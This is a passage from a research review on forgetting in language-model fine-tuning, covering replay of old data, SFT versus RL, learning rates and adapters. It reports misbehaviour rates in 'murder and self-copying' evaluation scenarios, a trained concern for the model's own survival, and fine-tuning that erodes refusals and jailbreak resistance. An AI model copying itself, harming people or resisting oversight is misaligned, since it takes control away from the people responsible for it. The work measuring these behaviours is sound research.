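Here *D* is the number of new tokens available, *N* is the number of weights and *p* is the share of replayed data. The constants depend on the kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new text and shrinks with model size. Replay reduces forgetting as much as multiplying the model's size by 1 + *Bp* would, where *B* ranges from 263 for legal text to 9,135 for mathematics problems.

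For code, the published constants are *A* = 85, *B* = 1,512, *E* = 0.05, α = 0.61 and β = 0.33. With 30 million tokens of code and the smallest model, the formula gives these rises in loss:

| Share of replay | Rise in loss on web text (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 |
| 0.5% | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.09 |

For the largest model, the rise was 0.12 without replay and 0.06 with 1% replay. Replay hardly affected how well the models learned the new text, and sometimes it helped by reducing overfitting.

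Under Bethune and colleagues' formula, mixing 1% pretraining data into later training reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it, although they conclude that 1% is enough to prevent it. The part of the rise in loss that replay can reduce shrinks by a factor of about 3.6 for a typical kind of text, 2 for Wikipedia and 28 for mathematics problems, the two extremes. The rest of the rise, the constant *E*, remains even when the later data is all web text. They attribute *E* to the learning rate, which is higher in later training than at the end of pretraining.

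A 1% share of replayed old text can be very small. In one run, it came to about 600,000 tokens by the time the model had learned the new material. With an even smaller supply of old text, long runs repeated it so often that the model overfitted to it as well.

Text unlike the pretraining data caused more forgetting in these experiments. This is compatible with the safety result, although it looks like the opposite. Wikipedia articles resemble web text, so training on them also gives the model practice at predicting web text. An Alpaca request may resemble a harmful request, but its answer gives the model no practice at refusing. Training on similar inputs probably reduces forgetting if the outputs are also similar, and increases it if they are different.

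Bethune and colleagues studied models that had no fine-tuned behaviours, so their 1% result is not direct evidence about refusals or instruction-following. Replaying web text to a chat model trains it on more plain documents, which alone can weaken instruction-following.

### Larger models, and what a loss figure hides

In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared fixed shares of replay in larger models, again before any chat training. They trained Nemotron-Nano-12B and Qwen3.5-9B on about 12 billion tokens, with legal text as the new material and general pretraining data as the replay. Lower numbers are better in every column.

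| Model | Replay | Loss on legal text | Rise in loss on general text | Fall in task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| Nemotron | 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| Nemotron | 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| Nemotron | 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| Qwen | 0% | 0.986 | 0.571 | 14.7 |
| Qwen | 10% | 0.988 | 0.075 | 7.0 |
| Qwen | 20% | 0.992 | 0.044 | 5.5 |
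| Qwen | 50% | 1.015 | 0.016 | 3.7 |

The first column of results shows how well the models learned the legal text, and the last two show what they forgot. The accuracy figure is the average drop across four groups of tests (knowledge, reasoning, common sense and other languages), with any improvement counted as zero.

With 10% replay, the rise in loss on general text shrank by 77% for Nemotron and 87% for Qwen, but the fall in accuracy shrank by only about half. Even when replay took up half the training budget, accuracy still fell by more than 3 points. A result based only on loss on text, such as the 1% rule, can therefore overstate how fully replay prevents forgetting.

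Replay only slightly reduced how much the models learned from the legal text. Their loss on that text started at 1.492 for Nemotron and 1.398 for Qwen, and with 50% replay it fell by 96% and 93% as much as it did without replay. Each figure comes from one run, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

The paper's own method scores new and old examples and fills each batch with the highest-scoring ones. It scores a new example by how much worse the current model predicts it than a model already specialised in the new material does. It scores an old example by how much worse the current model predicts it than the original model did. Replay of old examples is absent at first, because the model has not yet forgotten anything, and rises to between 19 and 32% of the batch by the end.

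On legal text with Nemotron, the method used 21% replay on average and reduced the accuracy loss to 4.9 points. Thede and colleagues emphasise that general loss rose 43% less than with a fixed 10% share, but the method also used about twice as much replay. Compared with a fixed 20% share, general loss rose 13% less, and the accuracy loss was only 0.6 points smaller. On German text with Qwen, a fixed 17% share preserved accuracy slightly better than the new method.

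Replay sometimes even helps a model learn the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. With the right share of web text mixed in, the models learned as much as they would have from up to 1.87 times as much new data without it. The benefit was greatest when pretraining had included little of the new material, and it disappeared when pretraining had included three-quarters of it.

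Kotha and Liang also fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to navigate websites. Mixing general instruction data into this training (replay) raised the model's navigation accuracy by up to 4.5%, which is evidence against the common objection that replay must hurt performance on the new task. They did not test whether replay also preserved the chat model's earlier behaviours.

### Replay that the model writes itself

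Developers who fine-tune someone else's model usually don't have its original training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had the model generate a substitute. In their simplest test, which resembles the 1989 addition experiment, a tiny language model learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding with a remainder. With ordinary training, accuracy on each old task collapsed. The researchers then tried freezing a copy of the current model before each new task and using it to generate examples of the earlier tasks. Training on these examples alongside the new task eliminated the forgetting.

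They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document. Despite its chat training, it produced text like its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

The training objective adds a term for the old material:

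total loss = loss on the new task + λ × loss on the replay text

The constant λ sets the weight on replay. The second term can be ordinary next-token loss or the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the current model's. Suppose the original model gives "the" a probability of 60% and "a" 40% at some point in the replay text. If the text has "the" there, next-token training pushes the probability of "the" up, whereas the KL term pushes both probabilities towards the original 60% and 40%.

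When Marek and colleagues replayed documents from OLMo 3's open training data as a stand-in for Llama's, the choice of loss made a large difference. With the KL term, these documents prevented almost all forgetting, as did Llama's own text. With next-token loss, forgetting was worse with the OLMo documents than with no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model was then learning another new kind of text besides Verilog.

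On average, next-token training on the model's own text pushes the weights in the same direction as the KL term, but each sampled token adds noise. This fits Thinking Machines' earlier finding that a Qwen model got worse at following instructions when trained on its own answers.

Self-written replay can also fail to prevent forgetting. A model with 6 million weights, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight, could not improve its Spanish without losing some English, however strong the replay. A copy pretrained on only 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without that loss. This supports the suspicion that very long pretraining makes small models more prone to forgetting, although nearly all of the paper's experiments used models with well under a billion weights.

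For the Llama model, forgetting meant lower scores on three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Text generated from an empty document contains few requests and probably no refusals, so keeping the model's predictions steady on it may or may not keep the model's behaviour steady in a conversation.

### Mixed in from the start, or added afterwards

The clearest evidence about a fine-tuned trait comes from de la Fuente and Conmy, who also trained Qwen3-32B on the philosophy of impermanence, using 9,963 examples from another model, Claude Opus. This training greatly reduced misbehaviour in the murder and self-copying scenarios but also lowered the score on a graduate-level science test. To prevent that drop, the researchers added 2,956 generic requests unrelated to the philosophy, making up 23% of the mixture, with answers that Qwen3-32B had written before it learned the trait.

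| Training | Science score | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-32B as released) | 70% | 40–46% |
| Trait examples only | 48% | 2–3% |
| Trait examples and Qwen's generic answers, mixed from the start | 69% | 4% |
| Trait examples first, Qwen's generic answers afterwards | 71% | 41% |
| Trait examples and Claude Sonnet's generic answers, mixed from the start | 39% | 1% |

Mixing in the generic answers from the start preserved the science score while barely weakening the trait, and three repeat runs gave very similar results. Adding the same kind of data afterwards restored the science score, but misbehaviour returned to roughly its original level, with retention of the trait between zero and about 0.1.

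The paper gives inconsistent figures for the run in which the generic answers came afterwards. Its results table gives 35% for the murder scenarios and 41% for both kinds together, but the text gives 48% for murder. This report uses the 41% figure. The trait is almost gone on either murder figure. This run was also earlier and separate, not a continuation of the other models, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its exact size.

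Qwen wrote the generic answers before it was trained on the trait, which may be one reason the trait was erased. Training on those answers moved the model back towards its earlier behaviour, and only the trait examples, when they were in the same mixture, counteracted this. The same kind of generic training caused the 88% and 39% losses in the two released versions of this model. In the arithmetic experiment by Marek and colleagues, by contrast, the replay came from a copy that had already learned every earlier task. Answers written by the trait-trained model might therefore do less harm, though requests unrelated to the trait would still give the model little practice at it.

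The mixture experiment changed the original training, and the good result in the table was measured before any later training, so it doesn't show that the trait would last. The researchers report that behaviours trained with a mixture survived later training better than those trained on trait examples alone, but most of those comparisons are based on single runs.

### Who wrote the generic answers

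The run in the last row of the table tested whether it matters who wrote the answers. Claude Sonnet answered the same 2,956 requests, and training on its answers did nothing to restore the science score, which ended at 39%, compared with 72% in the matching run with Qwen's answers. The trait held in both runs. General practice was therefore not enough to restore the score, and the answers had to be close to what the model would have written itself.

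Much of the lost ability came from the model failing to finish its responses. The model trained with Sonnet's answers gave a readable final answer to only 53% of the science questions, compared with 99% for the model trained with Qwen's. Allowing longer responses did not solve the problem in similar models. Those models also scored lower than the original model on the questions they did finish, so unfinished responses do not explain the whole loss.

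Two further experiments suggest that what matters is how surprising the text is to the model, and not who wrote it as such:

- **Other authors:** The researchers had several models rewrite examples that taught Qwen3.5-4B concern for animals or for its own survival. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its science score to between 57 and 60%, from 73 to 74% before training. Rewrites by the larger Qwen3.6-27B left it at 68 to 69%, about the same as rewrites by the small model itself.
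- **Surprising tokens:** In the philosophy data, they excluded from training the 5% of tokens that the original Qwen3-32B found least likely. This alone raised the science score from 48% to 63%, and misbehaviour stayed at 4%.

Familiar text may help only with long reasoning. For the model trained on concern for animals, MMLU scores did not clearly depend on who wrote the training text. A model can also learn less from familiar text. When Qwen3-32B wrote the philosophy examples itself, misbehaviour fell only to 12%. Training a model on its own answers is also a separate method, with effects beyond the choice of replay data.

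### Replay has to include the behaviour

These experiments suggest that replay preserves the behaviours that the replayed data exercises. Replaying web text preserved the ability to predict web text, and replaying generic answers preserved reasoning but not the philosophy. Thede and colleagues say their method has the same limit, since it cannot detect or repair the loss of anything missing from its pool of old data.

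Adding safety examples to the later data can reduce the loss of refusals. In a further test by Hsiung and colleagues, harmful requests with safe replies made up 3% of the later data. For the 7B model with 5,000 random safety examples, this lowered the unsafe-answer rate from 37% to 3% after training on SAMSum, without reducing the quality of the summaries, and from 41% to 23% after training on Alpaca. The effect may be smaller with Alpaca because its thousands of ordinary requests, all answered helpfully, weaken the effect of the safety examples, whereas SAMSum contains only conversations to summarise.

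Some of this benefit is new learning rather than retention. Mixing in the same 3% cut the rate after SAMSum from 56% to 18% in a model with no earlier safety training. The original training still helped, since the model that had it ended at a rate of 3%.

With SAMSum, adding a few hundred safety examples therefore did far more to preserve refusals than choosing between similar and dissimilar ones. Outside developers can produce such examples by having the original chat model answer suitable requests, as Thinking Machines did for the chat portion of its 70% document mix. This works only for behaviours the developers know about, because a general collection of requests is unlikely to include the situation that triggers a narrow habit. Training on such a collection may itself remove the habit, as in the philosophy experiment.

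## Does the method of later training matter?

The method matters, but less than early comparisons suggested. RL on a model's own answers usually preserves earlier abilities, while SFT can preserve or ruin them, depending largely on the learning rate. Tuning SFT's settings carefully closes much of the gap in average scores but helps instruction-following less. In one study, instruction-following still fell by up to 23 points with settings chosen to limit forgetting.

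### Comparing methods at equal gain

A fair comparison of training methods measures how much earlier behaviour the model loses under each method for the same gain on the new task, because a method can preserve more by teaching the model less. When Padmanabhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on news, for example, an adapter preserved more instruction-following than full training did, but it also taught the model less.

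Without that condition, even the same method can give opposite results. Joshi and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to call software tools. They trained it with SFT at two combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per step), and with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT).

| Later training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.2% | 73.3% |
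| SFT | 0.00005 | 64 | 67.4% | 40.1% |
| SFT | 0.00001 | 16 | 66.3% | 69.9% |
| SDFT | 0.00001 | 64 | 67.4% | 69.1% |

The first SFT run scores one point higher than the second on tool use, but it loses 33 points on IFEval, while the second loses 3. A developer who looked only at tool use would choose the first run. Someone who compared SDFT with only that run would wrongly attribute the whole difference to the method.

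Researchers usually address this problem as they do for model sizes, by training models with each method at many settings and comparing the best trade-offs each method achieves (its "Pareto frontier").

### The claim that RL finds nearby solutions

In September 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the frontiers of SFT and GRPO, an RL method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the better ones more likely. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or tool use. For mathematics and chemistry, SFT used worked answers by larger models. GRPO used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

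Under RL, the average score on six older tests hardly changed as the models improved at the new task. Under SFT, it fell sharply with even small gains in mathematics, while in chemistry and tool use it fell mostly as the models approached their highest accuracy.

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that one quantity explains the difference:

forgetting depends on the average of KL(earlier ‖ later) over the new task's prompts

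A developer can measure this quantity without any data from the old tasks. In the language models, a curve fitted to it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

For a controlled test, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image network, which they could train to completion hundreds of times. They first trained it on two tasks, recognising clothes and showing whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. In the second task, the network answered with a digit, and any even digit was correct for an even one, and any odd digit for an odd one. For a picture of a 4, "0", "2" and "8" were all correct. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes.

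Because many answers were correct, the researchers could vary which ones the network learned. In one SFT version, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit the label 1. Another used labels calculated to give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence from the starting network. The network forgot less after SFT on these "oracle" labels than after RL. Across all methods, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 to 58% for three measures of how far the weights had moved.

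Suppose the starting network, shown a 4, gives each of the five even digits a probability of 16% and the odd digits 20% in total. RL rewards any even digit, so it can reach perfect accuracy by raising the probability of each to 20%. The KL divergence of the new network from the old is ln(0.20 ÷ 0.16), or 0.22. SFT with the label 0 has to raise the probability of 0 to 100%, so the divergence is ln(1 ÷ 0.16), or 1.83.

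Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the perfect solution closest to the earlier model, as measured by KL(later ‖ earlier). They call this principle "RL's Razor". The opposite direction, KL(earlier ‖ later), predicted forgetting best, but the direction used in the proof still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting in the image network. The proof also assumes a mathematically convenient family of models, to which neural networks do not generally belong.

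The oracle result is strong evidence that the learned answers matter more than the algorithm, at least in this small network. The evidence is weaker for language models, and the older tests mostly measured pretrained abilities. Padmanabhan and colleagues found no reliable link between KL divergence on the training documents and the loss of instruction-following.

### The case for the model's own samples

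A month later, in October 2025, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) first released *Retaining by Doing*, which reached a similar conclusion with tests closer to fine-tuned behaviour. They trained four Llama and Qwen chat models on IFEval instructions, MMLU questions or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting by averaging results on the tasks not used in training, competition mathematics and two safety tests. Llama-3.3-70B generated the answers used for SFT.

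| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

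(All figures are percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.)

SFT and GRPO produced unequal gains, but in three of the six rows GRPO produced the larger gain and still did less damage. SFT on Countdown also harmed ordinary conversation, reducing Llama's AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 from 41.6% to zero, whereas GRPO raised it slightly to 42.0%.

RL differs from SFT in several ways, and both groups tested which of these differences reduces forgetting. Chen and colleagues removed the GRPO penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and forgetting stayed about the same except when Llama was trained on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether it helps to make wrong answers less likely as well as making right answers more likely, and found little difference. With or without this feature, methods that trained on answers sampled from the current model caused less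 forgetting than methods that used stored answers.

The samples also have to come from a recent version of the model. When Chen and colleagues ran SFT on correct answers generated once by the starting model, the model still forgot a great deal. When the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task. Sampling once per pass takes less compute than sampling at every step, as RL does.

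Chen and colleagues use a toy model to explain why RL preserves old behaviour better than SFT. SFT minimises KL(target ‖ model), which heavily penalises the model for giving low probability to anything in the target data. RL in effect minimises KL(model ‖ target), which penalises the model for producing outputs that are rare in the target. RL's advantage is surprising because one might expect SFT, which spreads probability widely, to preserve more old behaviour than RL, which concentrates it.

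When the toy model was a single bell curve sitting on the old task, RL forgot slightly more than SFT. The curve had to leave the old task to reach the new one, and by the time it had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new task, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under SFT and 0.70 under RL. RL forgot less than SFT when the model had two bell curves, one on the old task and a smaller one partway to the new task. RL moved the smaller curve to the new task and left the other nearly unchanged, while SFT also pulled probability away from the old curve, which lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old task. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the second case, since it already has many kinds of behaviour. When they moved the new task further away, RL began to forget as well.

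A weakness of the toy comparison is that SFT ran at 15 times RL's learning rate, and differences in learning rate turned out to matter in real models. At RL's rate, SFT did not learn the new task, and Chen and colleagues report no results for rates in between.

They also doubt that KL divergence fully explains forgetting. Across two small models, three tasks and three methods, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU with the 70B model's answers produced about three times as much divergence as training it on its own stored answers (9.2 against 3.0), but slightly less forgetting (11.9 points against 14.0). Pooling the tasks probably weakens the correlation, because divergences were far larger on Countdown than on the other tasks, but it doesn't affect the MMLU comparison, which comes from a single task.

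### The reply: lower the learning rate

In November 2026, Joshi and colleagues challenged the idea that SFT causes forgetting because it trains on answers the model didn't generate. They re-ran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, changing only the learning rate and batch size for SFT. They averaged each result over three runs.

| Model and new task | Original SFT: gain | Loss | Retuned SFT: gain | Loss | GRPO: gain | Loss |
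|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 | 33.0 | 12.1 | −0.6 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 | 25.9 | 18.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 | 20.8 | 24.6 | 3.9 | 21.6 | 0.3 |

With better settings, nearly all the forgetting in the 8B model disappeared. On MMLU, retuned SFT even learned more than the original SFT.

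*Retaining by Doing* reports a learning rate of 0.000005 for the 8B model, but the training script released with it sets a rate ten times higher, which Joshi and colleagues used. In their re-run, the model lost 33 points when trained on MMLU, close to the published 38.5, so the published results probably came from the higher rate.

Chen and colleagues tried a lower learning rate for SFT on the model's stored answers, and found that the model forgot less but also learned less, even with ten passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues also cut the batch size, in one case from 128 to 16, which gives eight times as many steps per pass. The extra steps may be why their models could learn at a low rate.

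Their main experiment compared SFT with SDFT, which resembles the context distillation described earlier. In SDFT, the model writes an answer to a prompt. A slowly updated copy of the model, which can also see an example answer, then computes probabilities for each token, and training moves the first model's probabilities towards the copy's. Like RL, SDFT trains on fresh samples from the model, but it learns from examples instead of a reward.

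Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry, tool use or US bar exam questions. They tried 21 settings for SFT and 42 for SDFT, then picked the run for each method with the highest sum of new-task accuracy and average accuracy on nine older categories. On chemistry, SFT gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 on the older categories, while SDFT gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. The two methods were almost equal on tool use. SDFT was clearly better only on the bar exam, where it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9.

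SDFT gave good results across a wider range of learning rates. But models trained with it could also forget badly, and choosing its settings by new-task accuracy alone lowered scores on older abilities by several extra points in two of the three tasks.

### What remains of the earlier claim

These results refute the claim that learning without forgetting requires the model's own samples, but training on those samples may still reduce forgetting. In the 1B model, GRPO still lost less than retuned SFT on both tasks, even though Joshi and colleagues tuned SFT but ran GRPO at only one setting. They also left out Countdown, where Chen and colleagues had found some of the largest losses, because the released SFT answers contained no reasoning.

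Joshi and colleagues also did not repeat the mathematics experiment in which Shenfeld and colleagues saw the sharpest losses. Poor settings are a less convincing explanation for those losses, because Shenfeld and colleagues had already tried learning rates as low as 0.00001 and batch sizes as small as 16. The two groups' chemistry results conflict directly, and nobody has explained why. Shenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could reach high accuracy through SFT only with a substantial loss of older abilities, while Joshi and colleagues got a loss of 1.4 points at a setting within the same range.

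The nine-category average understates how much both methods erode fine-tuned behaviours. This table gives the IFEval scores of the runs that Joshi and colleagues selected.

| Model | New task | Before | After SFT | After SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chemistry | 73.3% | 64.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tool use | 73.3% | 65.8% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bar exam | 73.3% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
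| Qwen2.5-14B | Chemistry | 70.4% | 66.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Tool use | 70.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Bar exam | 70.4% | 68.2% | 63.7% |

One chemistry run lost 1.4 points on average but 9 on instruction-following. SDFT did no better than SFT in any row and clearly worse in four, even though it trains on the model's own samples. This does not prove that SDFT is worse for instruction-following, because the selected SDFT runs often had a higher learning rate or learned more than the SFT runs. In the 7B tool-use row, however, the two methods had identical gains.

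After bar exam training, the 7B model's score for resisting jailbreak prompts also fell, from 21.5% to 10.7% with SFT and to 11.8% with SDFT.

### Choosing a learning rate

Joshi and colleagues do not explain why lower learning rates help. The step formula given earlier suggests part of the reason. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the progress on the new task, but if the step starts from a minimum of the old loss, it quadruples the increase in that loss. This can't be the whole explanation, because many small steps in the same direction raise the old loss as much as one large step of the same total length.

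Lower is not always better, since a model trained at a very low rate learns little. Adding a third pass through the chemistry data at a low rate recovered only some of the missing gain. A developer has to search for a compromise, and Joshi and colleagues offer a cheap way to do it:

1. Start with the smallest batch size and a learning rate in the middle of the range.
2. If the older scores fall by more than two points, try lower rates. Otherwise try higher ones.
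3. Take the best run and test the next larger batch size at the same rate. Continue only if the result improves.

This procedure needed four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, and its choice for the bar exam was within 2.7 points of the best. A developer who cares about a particular behaviour should use a test of that behaviour in step 2.

### SFT on a model's own saved answers

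In the experiment described earlier, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on its own answers. This is an extreme test of training on stored samples, because the model initially had nothing to learn from them. Its IFEval score still fell at any practical learning rate.

With unlimited samples, the first training step would do nothing, because the average gradient is

Σ p × ∇log p = ∇Σ p = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no slope. But a real batch is finite, so chance can still shift the model. Suppose the model opens half its replies to a certain request with "Certainly", and by luck 13 of the 20 replies in a batch do so. Training on that batch makes the word more likely. Thinking Machines suggests that as the model drifts away from its saved replies in this way, errors accumulate over long answers, as they do in training on another model's text.

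This explanation seems incomplete. The saved replies are still a fair sample of the original model's behaviour, so on average they should pull the model back towards it. The lasting damage probably comes from the random part of each training step, which a higher learning rate amplifies. Consistent with this, IFEval scores stopped falling when Thinking Machines gradually reduced the learning rate, although they did not recover before the rate reached zero.

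### Restoring old skills at the expense of instruction-following

The largest recent loss comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, a September 2026 study of training in stages. They took the base model Qwen3-8B through mathematics, web search, online customer service and finally instruction following. The last stage used RL and raised IFEval from 41.3% to 84.8%, but by then the model had lost much of its mathematics and search ability. Wang and colleagues tried three ways to restore it:

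- **On-policy distillation:** This is a version of the recovery step by Thinking Machines, with a saved copy from each stage as a target.
- **Self-distillation:** Four specialist models, each trained on one task, write answers. The main model then learns the good ones through SFT.
- **Merging:** The researchers average the weights of the four saved copies, with no further training.

| Method | Mathematics | Search | IFEval | Retention on IFEval |
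|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 33.5% | 84.8% | 1.00 |
| On-policy distillation | 21.3% | 45.2% | 84.6% | 1.00 |
| Self-distillation | 22.3% | 48.3% | 53.6% | 0.28 |
| Merging | 14.8% | 39.0% | 74.6% | 0.77 |

The first two methods restored mathematics and search by similar amounts, so this is close to a comparison at equal gain. One kept all the instruction-following and the other lost nearly three-quarters of what the last stage had added. (The paper prints the same 53.6% for a different method, which may be a copying error, but two versions of self-distillation with different data mixtures scored 53.8% and 54.0%.)

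Wang and colleagues also call their self-distillation method SDFT, but it is ordinary SFT on stored answers from other models, not the method Joshi and colleagues tested. Three of the four specialists followed instructions poorly, with IFEval scores between 40% and 62%, so the main model's loss may be partly a result of imitating them. The data also included answers from the fourth specialist, which scored 86.2%, but these did not prevent the loss.

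The earlier stages show that the method does not fully explain how much a behaviour decays. Customer-service training, which combined SFT and RL, lowered search performance from 45.2% to 14.6%, below its level before search training. Search training also combined SFT and RL, yet mathematics kept 0.87 of its gain through that stage. Customer service kept 0.86 of its gain through the final stage, which used RL alone. The order of tasks never changed, so the effects of method and task cannot be separated here.

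### Does RL for reasoning weaken instruction-following?

Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer, which may make them worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a test of whether models follow instructions while solving mathematics problems. Models often did so less reliably after RL for reasoning and after SFT on long reasoning written by another model. The problem was worse when the answers were longer. Simple remedies partly restored instruction following but made the reasoning less accurate.

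Other measurements show little or no loss from RL. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised Llama's Countdown score by 60 points without lowering its average score on the other tests, which included IFEval. In *ACLArena*, RL on mathematics lowered the base model's IFEval score from 46.0% to 43.3% but raised its score on IFBench, another test of instruction-following, from 14.4% to 17.1%. However, that model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so it had little instruction-following ability to lose.

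Differences in response length could explain why these findings conflict. A long chain of reasoning puts more text between the instruction and the final answer, which may make the model less likely to follow the instruction. Joshi and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens in their GRPO re-runs, which leaves little room for such long chains. The tests also differ. IFEval uses everyday requests, while MathIF uses problems that demand reasoning, so a model could do as well as before on IFEval and worse on MathIF.

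Separate scores for mathematics and instruction-following can also hide a drop in how often a model does both at once. A model that is correct on 80% of problems and follows instructions on 80% could do both on anywhere from 60% to 80% of them. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) examines whether RL preserves what users need, correct answers that also follow the instructions. RL that rewards only correct answers gives no extra reward for following the instructions too.

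The obvious remedy is to reward obedience as well. The final stage of *ACLArena* showed that RL can teach it, but these results do not establish how much of that reward long reasoning training would need.

### Adapters and full training

Many developers use adapters partly because they expect less forgetting. This expectation comes in large part from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024), which found that LoRA adapters learn less than full training and also forget less. If an adapter forgets less because it learns less, it may have no advantage over full training when both learn the same amount. When Thinking Machines trained a model on internal company documents, an adapter learned less than full training did, and the model still lost instruction-following.

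Newer evidence suggests that it matters which weights the later training changes. In the July 2026 comparison mentioned earlier, de la Fuente and Conmy continued training the adapter that had taught the philosophy of impermanence. This erased more of the philosophy than merging the adapter into the main weights and then training either a fresh adapter or all the weights at a low learning rate. One plausible reason is that the old adapter's few weights hold the whole behaviour, so training it further changes those weights at every step, whereas training a fresh adapter leaves them frozen and can only add to their effect.

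Most of these curves come from single runs, and generic requests teach no new skill that could be used to compare the three methods at equal amounts of learning. The same adapter may simply have learned more from each step. Training a fresh adapter doesn't always preserve the earlier behaviour either, since the secret habit described earlier collapsed even after the researchers merged the first adapter and trained a new one.

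The method used to teach the behaviour seemed to matter less. In another comparison by de la Fuente and Conmy, behaviours taught through an adapter survived the same later training about as well as those taught through full training. A developer who receives a model with its adapter still separate can merge the two before further training as a simple precaution, but the learning rate deserves at least as much attention.

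## Is a faded behaviour erased or only suppressed?

Much of what a faded behaviour depends on, such as the facts needed for an answer or the ability to recognise a harmful request, usually survives. It is less clear whether what fine-tuning added also survives. Researchers have restored lost refusals with as few as ten examples, but they did not check how quickly a model that had never learned to refuse would learn from the same examples.

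Later training erases a behaviour when it overwrites the weights that produced it, and only suppresses it when the weights still hold most of what the original training taught but something else now controls the output. The model has to relearn an erased behaviour from scratch, but it should relearn a suppressed one from fewer examples than a model that never had it would need. A small change to the weights should also restore a suppressed behaviour, and the model's internal activations should still carry the information that behaviour relies on.

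### A thin layer over older abilities

In 2023, two groups argued that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses its abilities rather than the abilities themselves. Kotha and colleagues proposed that a model infers from the prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the fine-tuning tasks. When they changed prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data, some of the lost ability returned. On this account, the model can still do the task in the prompt but fails because it attempts a different one.

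Jain, Kirk and colleagues reached a similar view in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), using small models whose abilities they knew exactly. In one experiment, they built a model that counted how often one letter appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count another letter. When they made the two counts always differ by the same amount in the new data, the model could keep its old counting and add a constant. They call such an addition a "wrapper". Removing a few weights or neurons often removed the wrapper, and a little training on the original kind of data also revived the old ability.

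Both groups studied abilities from pretraining. In a chat model, the fine-tuned behaviour is itself the wrapper, and Jain and colleagues warn that ordinary later training could accidentally remove a "safety wrapper". Pretrained abilities could therefore survive even if everything fine-tuning added were lost.

### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to separate a model's knowledge from its skill in using it. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and a university. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 of them and fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

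To test whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers took copies of it saved at different points in training. They retrained each copy on the old questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training recovered to 96%. The retraining questions contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts. Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting" and say the model had lost "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task.

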